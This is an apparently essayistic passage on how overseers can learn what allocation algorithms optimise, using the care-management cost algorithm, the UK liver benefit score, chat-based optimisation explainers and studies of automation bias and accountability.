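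A doctor questioning this algorithm about a case would have had little chance of finding the fault. A faithful answer would have listed the previous year's diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race, which the makers had excluded from the inputs. If the doctor had asked whether the predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients, the answer would have been reassuring, because the algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

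They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
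| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Each model was still fairly good at finding the patients the others were built to find, so ordinary accuracy tests did little to show how much the choice between them mattered.

The study's larger and better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, came from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure measures the gap in health between the groups more than it predicts the effect of a new target.

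After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Even a count of chronic conditions is a proxy for how much a patient would benefit. A programme does the most good by enrolling the people it can help most, who may not be the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the two groups are the same, because estimating the benefit to each patient is much harder than predicting illness.

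Cost is also a more reasonable target for some purposes than for others. Since December 2024, UCLA Health has used a model to select patients for a care-management programme, choosing the 250 in one insurance group with the highest predicted costs. It is evaluating the programme by randomisation. The programme aims to reduce the use of care, and predicted cost is closer to that goal than to health need. The model may still select expensive patients whose costs the programme cannot lower. A doctor who learned only that a patient ranked high because of earlier hospital stays could not tell whether the ranking was meant to reduce the use of care or to identify health need.

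### Five years of benefit

The designers of the United Kingdom's liver-offering scheme tried to measure benefit itself. Livers used to go to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by need. In March 2018 the transplant service introduced a national ranking for most adults waiting for a liver from a brain-dead donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more years of life gained from transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list as the expected results.

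The ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score. One statistical model estimates how long the patient would live without a transplant, and another estimates survival with the liver on offer. The score is the second estimate minus the first, but both estimates are capped at five years.

Two invented patients show what the limit can do. All the figures are in years.

| Patient | Life in the next five years without a transplant | Life in the next five years with one | Gain over five years | Gain over a lifetime |
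|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 25 |
| Aged 62 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 11 |

The score puts the older patient first, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years of life. Critics say the five-year limit disadvantages younger patients in this way.

Survival figures suggest how strong the effect could be. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 95% of adults who receive a first liver in a non-emergency operation are alive after one year and 83% after five. If deaths are spread evenly between those points, the average recipient lives for about 4.5 of the first five years. Someone certain to survive all five would live only half a year longer in that period, while the time patients can expect to live without a transplant varies far more. The score must therefore depend mainly on how soon a patient would die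 without a transplant, and decades of life beyond the first five years add nothing to it.

After the scheme began, livers did shift from younger to older patients. Death rates became more equal across age groups, and fewer patients died after a short time on the list. Whether this was an injustice depends on the objective. Someone who wants every patient to have the same chance of surviving the wait would see the more equal death rates as a success, while someone who wants to save the most years of life would object to the shift towards older patients. The two expected results on the service's page can conflict in this way, and a five-year limit favours preventing deaths on the list.

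The dispute reached *The Lancet*, where Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, answered responses to their criticism of the score. On the service's side, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) defended the scheme in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They reported that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not worsen. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives, and added that the service investigates signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage.

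Fewer deaths are a serious point in the scheme's favour, but the complaint about age remains, since total deaths can fall while younger patients wait longer. The scheme also replaced regional offering with national offering when it introduced the score, so comparing the years before and after can't show which change saved lives. A better defence of the five-year limit itself is that forecasts for the next five years rest on firmer data than forecasts for the next thirty, and that counting a whole lifetime would put older patients at a disadvantage instead.

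Patients could learn a lot about the score without learning any of this. When the scheme began, PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, told them that the score used their age, time on the list and blood tests, as well as features of the donor. Seven years later, patient groups complained in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) that the weights of these variables were still unclear. They asked the service to have the algorithm peer reviewed and to present it transparently.

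Some parts of the score reflect decisions rather than statistical findings. Being in hospital was a statistically significant factor in the score's models for patients without cancer, but NHS Blood and Transplant set that factor to zero in May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed it. From then on, a correct explanation of a patient's score would have shown no effect from being in hospital, and a clinician could conclude that being in hospital makes no difference to survival.

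The service has since reviewed the whole scheme. In his December message in *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe was one of the critics who signed the 2023 letter in *The Lancet*. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to the committee's recommendations and endorses those that address the disadvantage of PSC patients, who wait longer for a transplant. In July 2026 the service's public page still described the benefit score introduced in 2018.

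### Who sets the objective and who oversees the case

The surgeon who is offered a liver did not choose the five-year limit. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the review's recommendations go to the transplant service's medical director and senior managers. In the care-management case, the manufacturer chose the target and the hospital chose how to use the score, while the doctors saw only the patients referred to them.

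*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes strategic from practical decision-makers. A strategic decision-maker, such as a ministry, selects the algorithm and the social goals it should serve. A practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker in a job centre, makes the final decision about each person. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that the caseworker, usually treated as a safeguard in discussions of human oversight, can also unintentionally undo what the ministry intended if nobody has told her what that was.

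The ministry's objective is modelled as a main goal plus a weighted sum of statistics about society, such as the change in unemployment among women. Unlike the sum over individuals, these statistics depend on all the decisions together, so nobody can see from a single file whether men and women get training at equal rates. A caseworker who sees only applicants from one district can't tell whether her next decision brings the country closer to the goal or further from it.

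She therefore needs to know the goals and their relative weights, the long-term changes the ministry expects, and the decisions her colleagues are making elsewhere. Tschiatschek and colleagues also suggest giving her examples of cases in which the ministry would want her to depart from the recommendation. The ministry needs to know how often caseworkers change recommendations and why. Caseworkers may have information about people that the algorithm lacks, or they may be acting on prejudice. If the ministry chooses the algorithm that performs best on its own, a different one might have worked better once caseworkers had made their changes.

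The researchers illustrated the problem with simulations on old housing data, using computer models in place of caseworkers. In one simulation, a wide range of other weightings of two fairness goals would have changed no more than 1% of the decisions made under the intended weighting. A few overrides can therefore be enough to replace one set of priorities with another, and someone who sees only the decisions may be unable to tell which priorities produced them.

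Another simulation, which compared one national policy with policies adjusted to each of two districts, provides weaker support. Adjusting to the districts improved one fairness measure and worsened the other, but both differences were small compared with their margins of error. The national policy also answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 45% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The argument that local decisions can miss a national goal doesn't depend on this simulation, which can't show how large the problem would be in a real job centre.

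### Should overseers reopen the objective?

Some people would conclude that overseers should leave the objective alone. They would have a public body debate and settle it openly, and the people who handle single cases would then apply it. A doctor who argues for her own patient is arguing against another patient whom she will never meet. If each doctor could choose her own time limit for counting benefit, a patient's chance of a liver would depend partly on how persuasive the doctor was. Tschiatschek and colleagues accept much of this. They think the strategic decision-maker should have the power to set long-term goals, and that overseers should correct the algorithm's errors to serve those goals.

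The care-management study gives this view some empirical support, because the doctors' discretion did little to correct the bias and changing the prediction target would have done far more. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have raised it to 29.2%.

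But the argument assumes that the system uses the objective the public agreed to. The stated purpose of the care-management algorithm was to find people with complex health needs, but it ranked people by cost. An overseer can't apply an agreed objective faithfully if she doesn't know the system is using a different one, and she would not have learned this from explanations of individual scores.

Knowing the target would also let a doctor correct some cases without reopening any earlier decision. If she knows that the score predicts cost, she will be suspicious when a very sick patient who rarely sees a doctor gets a low one, and she can enrol that patient on the basis of the programme's stated purpose. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania similarly used their discretion to weigh allegations that the risk score left out. If the doctor also reports such cases, the hospital has evidence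 that its proxy is failing.

This suggests that the overseer should depart from a recommendation when she knows a relevant fact that the system lacks, or when the proxy has plainly failed to measure what it stands for. If she disagrees with the aims or their weights, she should take that to the body that set them. The two kinds of objection are hard to separate in practice. A surgeon may protest that her 25-year-old patient could live for another fifty years. The score ignores that fact, but it does so because the transplant service chose a five-year limit. Her patient needs a liver now, but her objection belongs with the service's committee, which may take years to act on it.

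## How can a dialogue show what an allocation optimises?

A doctor can find out what an allocation system maximises by asking about someone it left out. If the system works out the best allocation that includes that person, it can report how much worse that allocation is, and the unit of the difference shows what the system maximises. This extends the contrastive question from a single prediction to a group of people competing for the same places.

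Suppose a care-management programme has two places and three candidates.

| Patient | Predicted medical cost next year | Chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | 3 |
| B | $7,000 | 2 |
| C | $5,000 | 5 |

The system recommends A and B. The doctor considers C the sickest and asks, "Why not C?" The system turns her question into a constraint, a rule that any solution must obey: C gets a place. It changes nothing else and solves the problem again. Patients A and C have a total predicted cost of $14,000, and B and C have a total of $12,000, so the best allocation that includes C is A and C. The original pair had a total of $16,000, which makes the loss $2,000. If f(x) is the quantity the system maximises, and x_C is 1 when C gets a place, then

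loss = (largest possible f(x)) − (largest possible f(x) with x_C = 1)

The system can reply that C would replace B, which would lower the chosen patients' total predicted cost by $2,000. The doctor may be surprised that a lower cost counts against an allocation. She can infer that the system selects patients with high predicted costs, although she had assumed it selected sick ones.

A system that maximised the number of chronic conditions would have chosen A and C, who have 8 between them, compared with 5 for A and B. If the doctor asked "why not B?", it would reply that B would replace A, reducing the total from 8 to 7.

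When each patient takes up one place, the system can find the loss by comparing C with the lowest-ranked patient it chose. When patients require different amounts of nursing time, or a rule links one case to another, including one person may displace several, so the system needs to solve the problem again. A complete reply lists everyone whose result would change.

The system also has to tell the doctor what its score measures and over what period, such as total medical cost in the coming year. It could truthfully answer that including C would lower the allocation's score by 12.5%, but she would learn nothing about the objective. Designers of a system meant to find the sickest patients might label predicted cost "health need". The system would then reply that including C lowers the total health need served, which would mislead her more than a vague answer would.

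### Splitting the value into named parts

Many allocations combine several aims, which makes a single loss hard to interpret. Suppose the programme gives each patient one point for every $1,000 of predicted cost and half a point for every chronic condition. Patients A and B score 18.5 together, while A and C score 18, so the system still recommends A and B. Asked "why not C?", it answers that replacing B with C would lower the total by half a point, but the doctor cannot tell what that half point stands for.

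Reward decomposition keeps the parts of a value separate so that people can compare them. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) for systems that learn from experience which actions earn the most reward. Such a system normally estimates one total for each possible action. With decomposition, it estimates each named kind of reward separately and adds the estimates to get the total. The same approach works for the programme's two allocations.

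| Allocation | Points for predicted cost | Points for chronic conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 | 2.5 | 18.5 |
| A and C | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Difference | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The doctor can now see that the system chose $2,000 more in predicted cost over three more chronic conditions. She can also work out what would reverse the recommendation. If each condition were worth w points, A and B would score 16 + 5w and A and C would score 14 + 8w, so the system would recommend A and C if w exceeded two thirds. If she objects, she can tell the people who set the weight which choice she disagrees with.

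Seeing a system's expected rewards broken down by type does not guarantee that people understand the system. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues tested how well 124 people understood a system that played a simple strategy game. The only participants who understood it significantly better than those given no explanation had both a set of bars showing the expected reward of each type and a display of what the system was attending to.

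A decomposition also contains only the parts that the designers included. If the programme scored only cost, the decomposition would have no part for chronic conditions, and the doctor would have to notice that it was missing.

### From a typed question to a constraint

Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, built re-solving into a chat system for people who use optimisation models but cannot read them, such as logistics coordinators. A language model interprets the question and then uses a solver, the program that finds the best solution. OptiChat has prepared functions for most kinds of question, including "what if?", but a why-not question can propose any alternative, so the language model has to write the new constraint in code.

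A what-if question can also reveal the objective. If the doctor asked what would happen with a third place, the system would add C and report that the total predicted cost had risen by $5,000. She would learn that the objective is measured in dollars without arguing for a particular patient.

Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 models, mostly of factories, supply chains and energy systems. It answered 54.1% of the why-not questions correctly with GPT-4o, 62.2% with GPT-4.1 and 78.4% with o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. With o3, it answered at least 87% of every other kind of question correctly. Newer language models may do better, but the remaining mistakes could be hard to spot.

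Nearly half of GPT-4.1's errors were code or function calls that failed to run, which a user or the system could notice. Of o3's errors, 65% were logical, meaning the instructions ran but did not match what the user meant. Although o3 made fewer errors overall, these shares imply that it made about 12 logical errors and GPT-4.1 made about six.

In the care-management example, the doctor might ask, "Why not C instead of A?" The system should put C in and keep A out, which gives an allocation of B and C and a loss of $4,000. If it puts C in without keeping A out, it will report a loss of $2,000, and the reply will look just as sensible. The doctor could catch this mistake if the reply listed the alternative allocation, because A would still be in it.

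### Reasons without amounts

In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of misreading a question by preparing templates. For "why this instead of that?", the template adds one option and removes the other. Their method then searches for reasons why the alternative is no better. They deliberately chose not to calculate the loss, because they consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations.

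For the programme that maximises cost, the method would check whether any allocation satisfies three conditions: C has a place, there are only two places, and the total predicted cost is at least $16,000. No allocation does, so the solver then looks for a smallest set of conditions that cannot all hold together. That set contains all three, since dropping any one would make a solution possible. The system links the conflicting conditions in a graph, describes each in a prepared phrase, and gives the result to a language model to write up.

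This answer would reveal the objective, because the target of $16,000 is part of the conflict. Other answers would not reveal it. In one of the researchers' examples, a student asks why a degree plan does not put a basic programming course in the fourth semester. The plan's objective is to match the skills needed for the student's chosen job, but the reasons given concern only prerequisites and the terms in which later courses run. Those rules alone ruled out the fourth semester, so the explanation did not involve the objective. An overseer who wants to learn the objective has to ask about an alternative that the rules allow.

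Sometimes the alternative is just as good. The same course could have gone in the third semester without breaking a rule or making the plan worse. The solver found no conflict, so the correct answer was that there was no reason against the move. Given only the plan and the data, GPT-4o answered that the move would violate the timing of prerequisites. This answer reflected the question's assumption that something must be wrong with the alternative. In a real allocation, such an answer would hide from the overseer that they could choose differently without a worse result on the objective.

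GPT-4o also included more of the relevant reasons when it was given the graph. Its explanations mentioned 84% of them for degree plans and 85% for project schedules, compared with 64% and 69% when it received the same reasons as an unconnected list. However, a reader would need about 21 years of formal education to follow the degree-plan explanations easily, according to a standard readability formula. Lera-Leri and colleagues did not test whether people understood the explanations or made better decisions.

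An overseer deciding whether to overrule a recommendation needs to know how much worse the alternative scores on the programme's measure, as well as the reasons for the recommendation. A doctor might readily give up $2,000 on that measure for a much sicker patient but hesitate at $12,000, and couldn't tell these cases apart if the explanation included no figure.

### Asking for a different balance

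Why-not questions test an existing recommendation. An overseer may also want to see what the system would recommend if its aims had different weights. Ceyhan (2026) describes and tests *ParetoChat*, a system that translates requests such as "balance the aims equally" into weights or priorities, runs the solver, and shows the user both the result and the settings that produced it.

Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tried the system on past data about assigning orders to couriers. One case had 349 orders and 284 couriers. The table shows two of the three aims, in total minutes. The third, delay in picking up orders, never exceeded nine minutes.

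| Request | Delivery delay | Travel to pick up orders |
|---|---|---|
| Find a balanced solution | 166 | 340 |
| Minimise delivery delay | 144 | 381 |
| Minimise travel to pick up orders | 368 | 286 |
| Find a solution between the last two | 177 | 329 |

Moving from the balanced solution to the one with the least delay saves 22 minutes of delay and adds 41 minutes of travel. A manager can judge that trade-off without knowing what a weight of 0.44 means. Similarly, an employment agency could see how many fewer people would find work if it gave more places to the long-term unemployed.

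In the second case, with 449 orders, ParetoChat mistranslated the user's request for the least possible delivery delay. It gave delay 80% of the weight, which still let the solver accept more delay to do better on other aims, and the total delay came to 288 minutes. When the user asked it to minimise delay further and report the lowest figure it could reach, it used the same weights and returned the same solution. When the user repeated the request, it raised the weight to 90% and the delay fell to 285 minutes. It gave delay absolute priority only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method", the technical name for ranking aims in strict order.

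That last attempt also produced 285 minutes, so the mistranslation made very little difference here. But a doctor or a caseworker probably wouldn't know the technical term, and could notice the problem only by looking at the displayed weights and understanding that 80% does not mean "at any cost".

The final solution was slightly worse than the one before it, with ten minutes of pick-up delay instead of four and the other totals unchanged. The company's solver finds good solutions quickly but does not guarantee the best one. If it missed the best allocation the first time, its answer to a why-not question could understate the loss from the overseer's alternative, or even show that the alternative is better than the original recommendation. A system with such a solver should tell her that its figures are approximate.

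Ceyhan also tested ParetoChat in simulations in which a language model played the decision-maker. A hidden formula scored each solution, and the simulated decision-maker learned only the scores of the solutions it saw. On average, it looked at five to seven solutions per session with ParetoChat and about nine to 25 with two established methods. However, ParetoChat found the best solution less consistently. Human users might also tire, change their minds or misread a trade-off, which the simulations do not measure.

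ParetoChat can vary only the aims that its designers have entered. Ceyhan acknowledges that the system depends on these aims capturing what matters and does not systematically search for hidden criteria. In a programme set up to maximise predicted cost and minimise travel, a doctor could explore every balance between the two without learning that the system leaves out chronic conditions.

### People who had to find a good plan

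The best evidence on how people use such dialogues comes from a planning experiment in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026). In it, 131 online participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The afternoon was too short for all 19 activities, each of which was worth a number of points. Participants could ask why a plan left an activity out, or what they would have to give up to include it.

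Sixty-five participants picked questions from a list and got answers from templates. The other 66 could type questions or choose ones that a language model suggested, and language models also worded the answers. Participants with the language models averaged 20.8 points out of 27, and those with the templates averaged 20.5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 1.2 points in favour of the templates to about 1.8 in favour of the language models. Participants still rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful.

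They also asked about half as many questions with it, about 11 compared with 23. One typed question, such as whether any more activities would fit, could replace many template questions. The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not measure the accuracy of its summaries of the answers. They had also switched off the component that turns a newly typed goal into formal language, so the experiment did not test what happens when the system misinterprets a goal.

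The participants knew how many points each activity was worth, but the system did not have this information. When a system's objective is hidden, it is instead the overseer who lacks the values and has to discover them. The study therefore does not show whether conversation would help her do this.

### When the conversation writes the objective

In the systems described so far, experts define the aims, and the conversation explains or reweights them. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which a planner types a request in ordinary language and a language model writes the objective as computer code.

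They designed it with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Some women stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few of them. ARMMAN's existing allocation system chooses whom to call so as to keep as many women listening as possible, counting each listener equally. A planner who wants to favour a disadvantaged group normally needs a specialist to rewrite the objective.

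With the Decision-Language Model, the planner types the request, and Google's Gemini Pro writes several candidate reward functions, which are formulas that assign a value to each woman's listening. The system trains an allocation policy on each formula and simulates the calls. The language model reads a summary of which groups benefited, picks the formula that seems to fit the request best, and uses it as an example when writing the next set of candidates.

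Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests in a simulation based on anonymous records of 7,668 mothers. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 matched allocating calls at random and 1 matched a policy trained on a human-written formula for the same request. The full system averaged 0.93, but 0.87 when it did not review simulated results. ARMMAN's usual objective scored 0.57, but it was not designed for the priorities in these requests.

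The average score can hide large differences between what a planner wants and what the formula contains. One request was to favour older mothers. The intended formula gave 2.1 points for a listening mother in the oldest group and 0.1 for any other listening mother, a ratio of 21 to 1. In the published example of the full system's output, the values were 1.2 and 1. Both formulas favour older mothers, so the same summary in words could describe either one.

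The request also does not specify how much other mothers may lose. Health workers can make a limited number of calls, so favouring one group leaves fewer for everyone else. Verma and colleagues address this in *Balancing Act* (2024) with the Social Choice Language Model. A language model still proposes the formulas, but a separate component chooses between them using a trade-off rule the user has selected.

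Suppose one formula scores 9 for helping older mothers and 2 for helping mothers on low incomes, while another scores 5 for each. If the planner adds the scores, the first formula wins, 11 to 10. If she compares each formula's lower score, to protect the worse-served aim, the second wins, 5 to 2. She has to decide which rule is fair, and others can see her decision. In simulated tests, using a separate component to apply the rule led to more balanced formulas than language models chose on their own. The component still needs a correct measure of each aim.

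### How a planner could notice a mistranslated aim

Another request asked the Decision-Language Model to favour "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant those who used a husband's or a family phone. In the published example, the first version of the formula favoured mothers who could not read, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. After the review step, the formula favoured only mothers who used a husband's phone and were also affiliated with an NGO, ARMMAN or a primary health centre. The table shows the value of keeping different mothers listening.

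| Mother | Value in the intended formula | Value in the generated formula |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a family phone | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Uses her husband's phone, without one of these affiliations | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Uses her husband's phone, with one of these affiliations | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Uses her own phone | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The review step could not reliably find the mistake, because the same language model interpreted the request and judged the results. If the model took "technically challenged" to mean unable to read, it would look for a policy that helped mothers who could not read and conclude that it had succeeded. The researchers could calculate a score because they had already written the correct formula, but a planner who uses the system to avoid writing a formula has no such score.

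She could read the formula itself, which is short, and see that "husband's phone and an affiliation" differs from what the researchers meant. But someone who typed a vague request may not have decided what she meant, and could accept the first definition she sees.

She could also check the simulated results for each group. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to monitor these results and step in where necessary. A breakdown by age and income would show whether older mothers had benefited, but it might not reveal that mothers with family phones had lost their priority. She would have to ask for the breakdown relevant to her request.

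A more direct method is to test invented cases, as the loan officer did with altered files. The planner invents a few mothers, notes which ones her request should favour, and asks the system what value it assigns to keeping each one listening. The family-phone case would expose this error at once. If she tested only a mother with her own phone and an affiliated mother with her husband's phone, both answers would match her expectations, so she also needs to include cases near the edges of the group.

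Who gets a call depends on both the value assigned to keeping a mother listening and the system's estimate of how much a call would change her behaviour. The system might therefore correctly pass over a mother whose listening is given a high value, because she would listen anyway. When a planner asks why a mother was not called, the answer should show these two quantities separately, as reward decomposition would. Otherwise the planner could mistake a sensible prediction for an error in how their aim was translated into the system's objective, or the reverse.

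The system might have prevented the problem by asking whether "technically challenged" meant having no phone of one's own, being unable to read, or something else. In *Ask before you optimize* (2026), Ge and colleagues study clarifying questions that a system asks before it builds its model. According to Ceyhan, the researchers evaluate which questions a system should ask, when it should stop asking, and whether it silently assumes business rules that nobody specified.

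An unstated assumption is especially dangerous because the resulting model can be mathematically correct. The answer to a why-not question would then give the true loss, but measured against the wrong aim. If the system asks the planner and records both the question and the answer, a later overseer can at least see where the definition came from. But a planner offered only the options "cannot read" and "has no phone of her own" may never mention women who own a phone but struggle to use it.

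### Explanations designed to convince

Some work on explaining allocations counts an explanation as successful if people accept the allocation. In *Explainable Shapley-Based Allocation*, Nizri and colleagues (2022) developed explanations for dividing a joint payoff by the Shapley value, the averaging rule that SHAP also uses. The rule satisfies several formal principles of fairness, but some of its divisions look unfair to people. Participants rated the same division as fairer when they read the new explanations instead of a standard one.

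That is a reasonable aim if everyone has agreed on the principles and people have misunderstood how they apply. But a fairness rating can't show whether an explanation would also persuade people to accept a division that breaks those principles. In the care-management example, if a persuasive account of why C missed out led a doctor to stop objecting, that would count as a success, even though the system was maximising the wrong thing.

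Chen and colleagues, who designed OptiChat, use similar language when they present an exchange with the system as a way to help practitioners "embrace unanticipated decisions". In the exchange, a model recommends building two recovery centres, which process returned products, and a manager asks why one would not be enough. OptiChat sets the number to one, finds that no solution exists, and reports this.

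The solver established that one centre was impossible under the model's figures. The reply's suggestion that a single centre might lack capacity is a plausible guess at the reason. A manager who knows the sites may have good reason to doubt the capacity figure, and OptiChat can help her check it. She could ask how much larger a single centre would have to be for the plan to work. If the answer was 5%, and she knew one site had room to expand, her objection would have exposed a weakness in the model. A test that measured only whether she accepted the second centre would record her doubt as a failure of the explanation.

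## Does an explanation make the overseer answerable for the decision?

Suppose a loan officer follows a recommendation to refuse an applicant, and the credit record behind it turns out to belong to someone else. She may feel that the system made the decision, but the bank may still discipline her. When its credit committee asks why she refused the loan, she may be able to offer only the system's explanation. A person can therefore be blamed for a decision without feeling responsible for it or being able to justify it, and an explanation may change one of these three things without changing the others. Accountability in Bovens's sense depends mainly on justification.

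### Expecting to be questioned

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether people check a machine more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report an event and sometimes recommended an action that other, more reliable instruments contradicted. They missed fewer events and followed fewer of the wrong recommendations when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the work, such as response time, did not bring the same improvement. A bank that holds its officers accountable for the number of files they close should therefore not expect them to check the machine more closely.

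The participants could check reliable instruments if they made the effort. A loan officer judging a borderline applicant may have no equally reliable source to check, and holding the officer accountable does not provide one.

An earlier experiment with professional pilots shows that being held accountable and feeling accountable can have different effects. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This second finding is a correlation, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Imposing accountability may also have had little effect because professionals already feel a sense of duty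 that an experimenter's instructions can't increase much.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and when they don't know their audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision rather than a particular outcome.

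When these conditions fail, people often do something easier than thinking critically. They tend to move towards what the audience wants if they know it, and to look for arguments to defend their position if they have already committed themselves. Suppose the bank's managers chose the decision aid and often praise it. An officer who follows it and turns out to be wrong can say that her colleagues would have made the same mistake, but she can't say that if she wrongly overrules it. Holding her to account could then make her defer to the aid more.

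The timing matters especially for explanatory dialogue. An officer who has already accepted a recommendation can use the conversation to collect arguments for the committee, and a fluent system will supply many of them. But if she expects the committee to ask what evidence could have changed her mind, she has a reason to ask the system that question first.

### Does the explanation make the decision feel like the machine's?

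If people check more when they feel answerable, an explanation that makes the outcome seem to be the system's responsibility could lead them to check less. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 200 people that looked for this effect. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. Just over half of them also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that its recommendations were right exactly half the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

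On average, participants gave up about one right answer because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of right advice. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who had seen explanations rated it more transparent. Participants who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and assign it more responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more right answers.

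In the statistical model, however, people who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers than others with the same level of trust and the same view of who was responsible. The coefficient for this direct path was −0.255, but the paths through trust and responsibility added up to +0.428, so overall, finding the AI more transparent was associated with giving up more right answers (+0.173). Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people scrutinise advice but also make them trust the AI and hold it responsible, and that the second effect can outweigh the first.

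That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because only the explanation was randomized. Participants answered the questionnaire after the 12 decisions, so those who had already switched to the AI's answer several times had good reason to say it was responsible. One item asked about the AI's "responsibility (contribution)", and by then the AI had contributed to their decisions. Switching answers may therefore have led participants to feel that the AI was responsible, rather than that feeling leading them to switch.

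The simple comparison between the two groups gives much weaker evidence. The correlation between seeing an explanation and the number of right answers given up was 0.105. With 200 people, a correlation at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The correlation between seeing an explanation and holding the AI responsible was no more convincing, at 0.100. The study found that people who held the AI responsible for the outcome also tended to defer to it, but it did not establish that explanations made people feel less responsible or give up more right answers.

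The paper also stresses that trust and responsibility predicted lost answers but not corrected ones. Yet the net association between transparency and corrected answers was 0.174, almost the same as for lost answers. People who found the AI more transparent changed their minds more often in both directions. Similarly, participants in earlier experiments became more likely to accept advice whether or not it was right.

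Among other safeguards, Matschak and colleagues suggest displaying a notice such as "Final decision authority remains with you" and requiring users to justify any change of mind prompted by an explanation. They tested neither in the study. The two would probably have different effects. An officer who reads the notice learns that she will take the blame, but gets no help with the case. Having to justify a change of mind in writing might make her notice that she has no justification for it.

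### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having little control over it. She named this position after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the system and the organisations behind it.

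One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped, but a control-room light led the operators to think the valve had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. An unfaithful explanation can put a loan officer in the same position, because it appears to show what caused a recommendation but shows something else.

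Even a faithful explanation can increase the blame on the overseer. An officer who receives only a score can say that she had no way of knowing what was wrong with it. If the system also displays its reasons, the bank can reply that the fault was visible on her screen. The hospital clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues could have faced this argument, because the explanations exposed the AI's bias without making them significantly better at resisting it. They had formally been informed, but the information did not give them enough control to prevent the errors.

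Control also requires time. At the pace of the language-model chat in the Delft loan study, an officer would need more than five hours to review 50 files, although that figure includes time spent on questionnaires. A bank that allows her two minutes per file can let her ask unlimited questions and still know that she will ask very few. The supplier can add to the problem by including in its terms of use a duty to verify every output, which the bank accepts and passes on to her.

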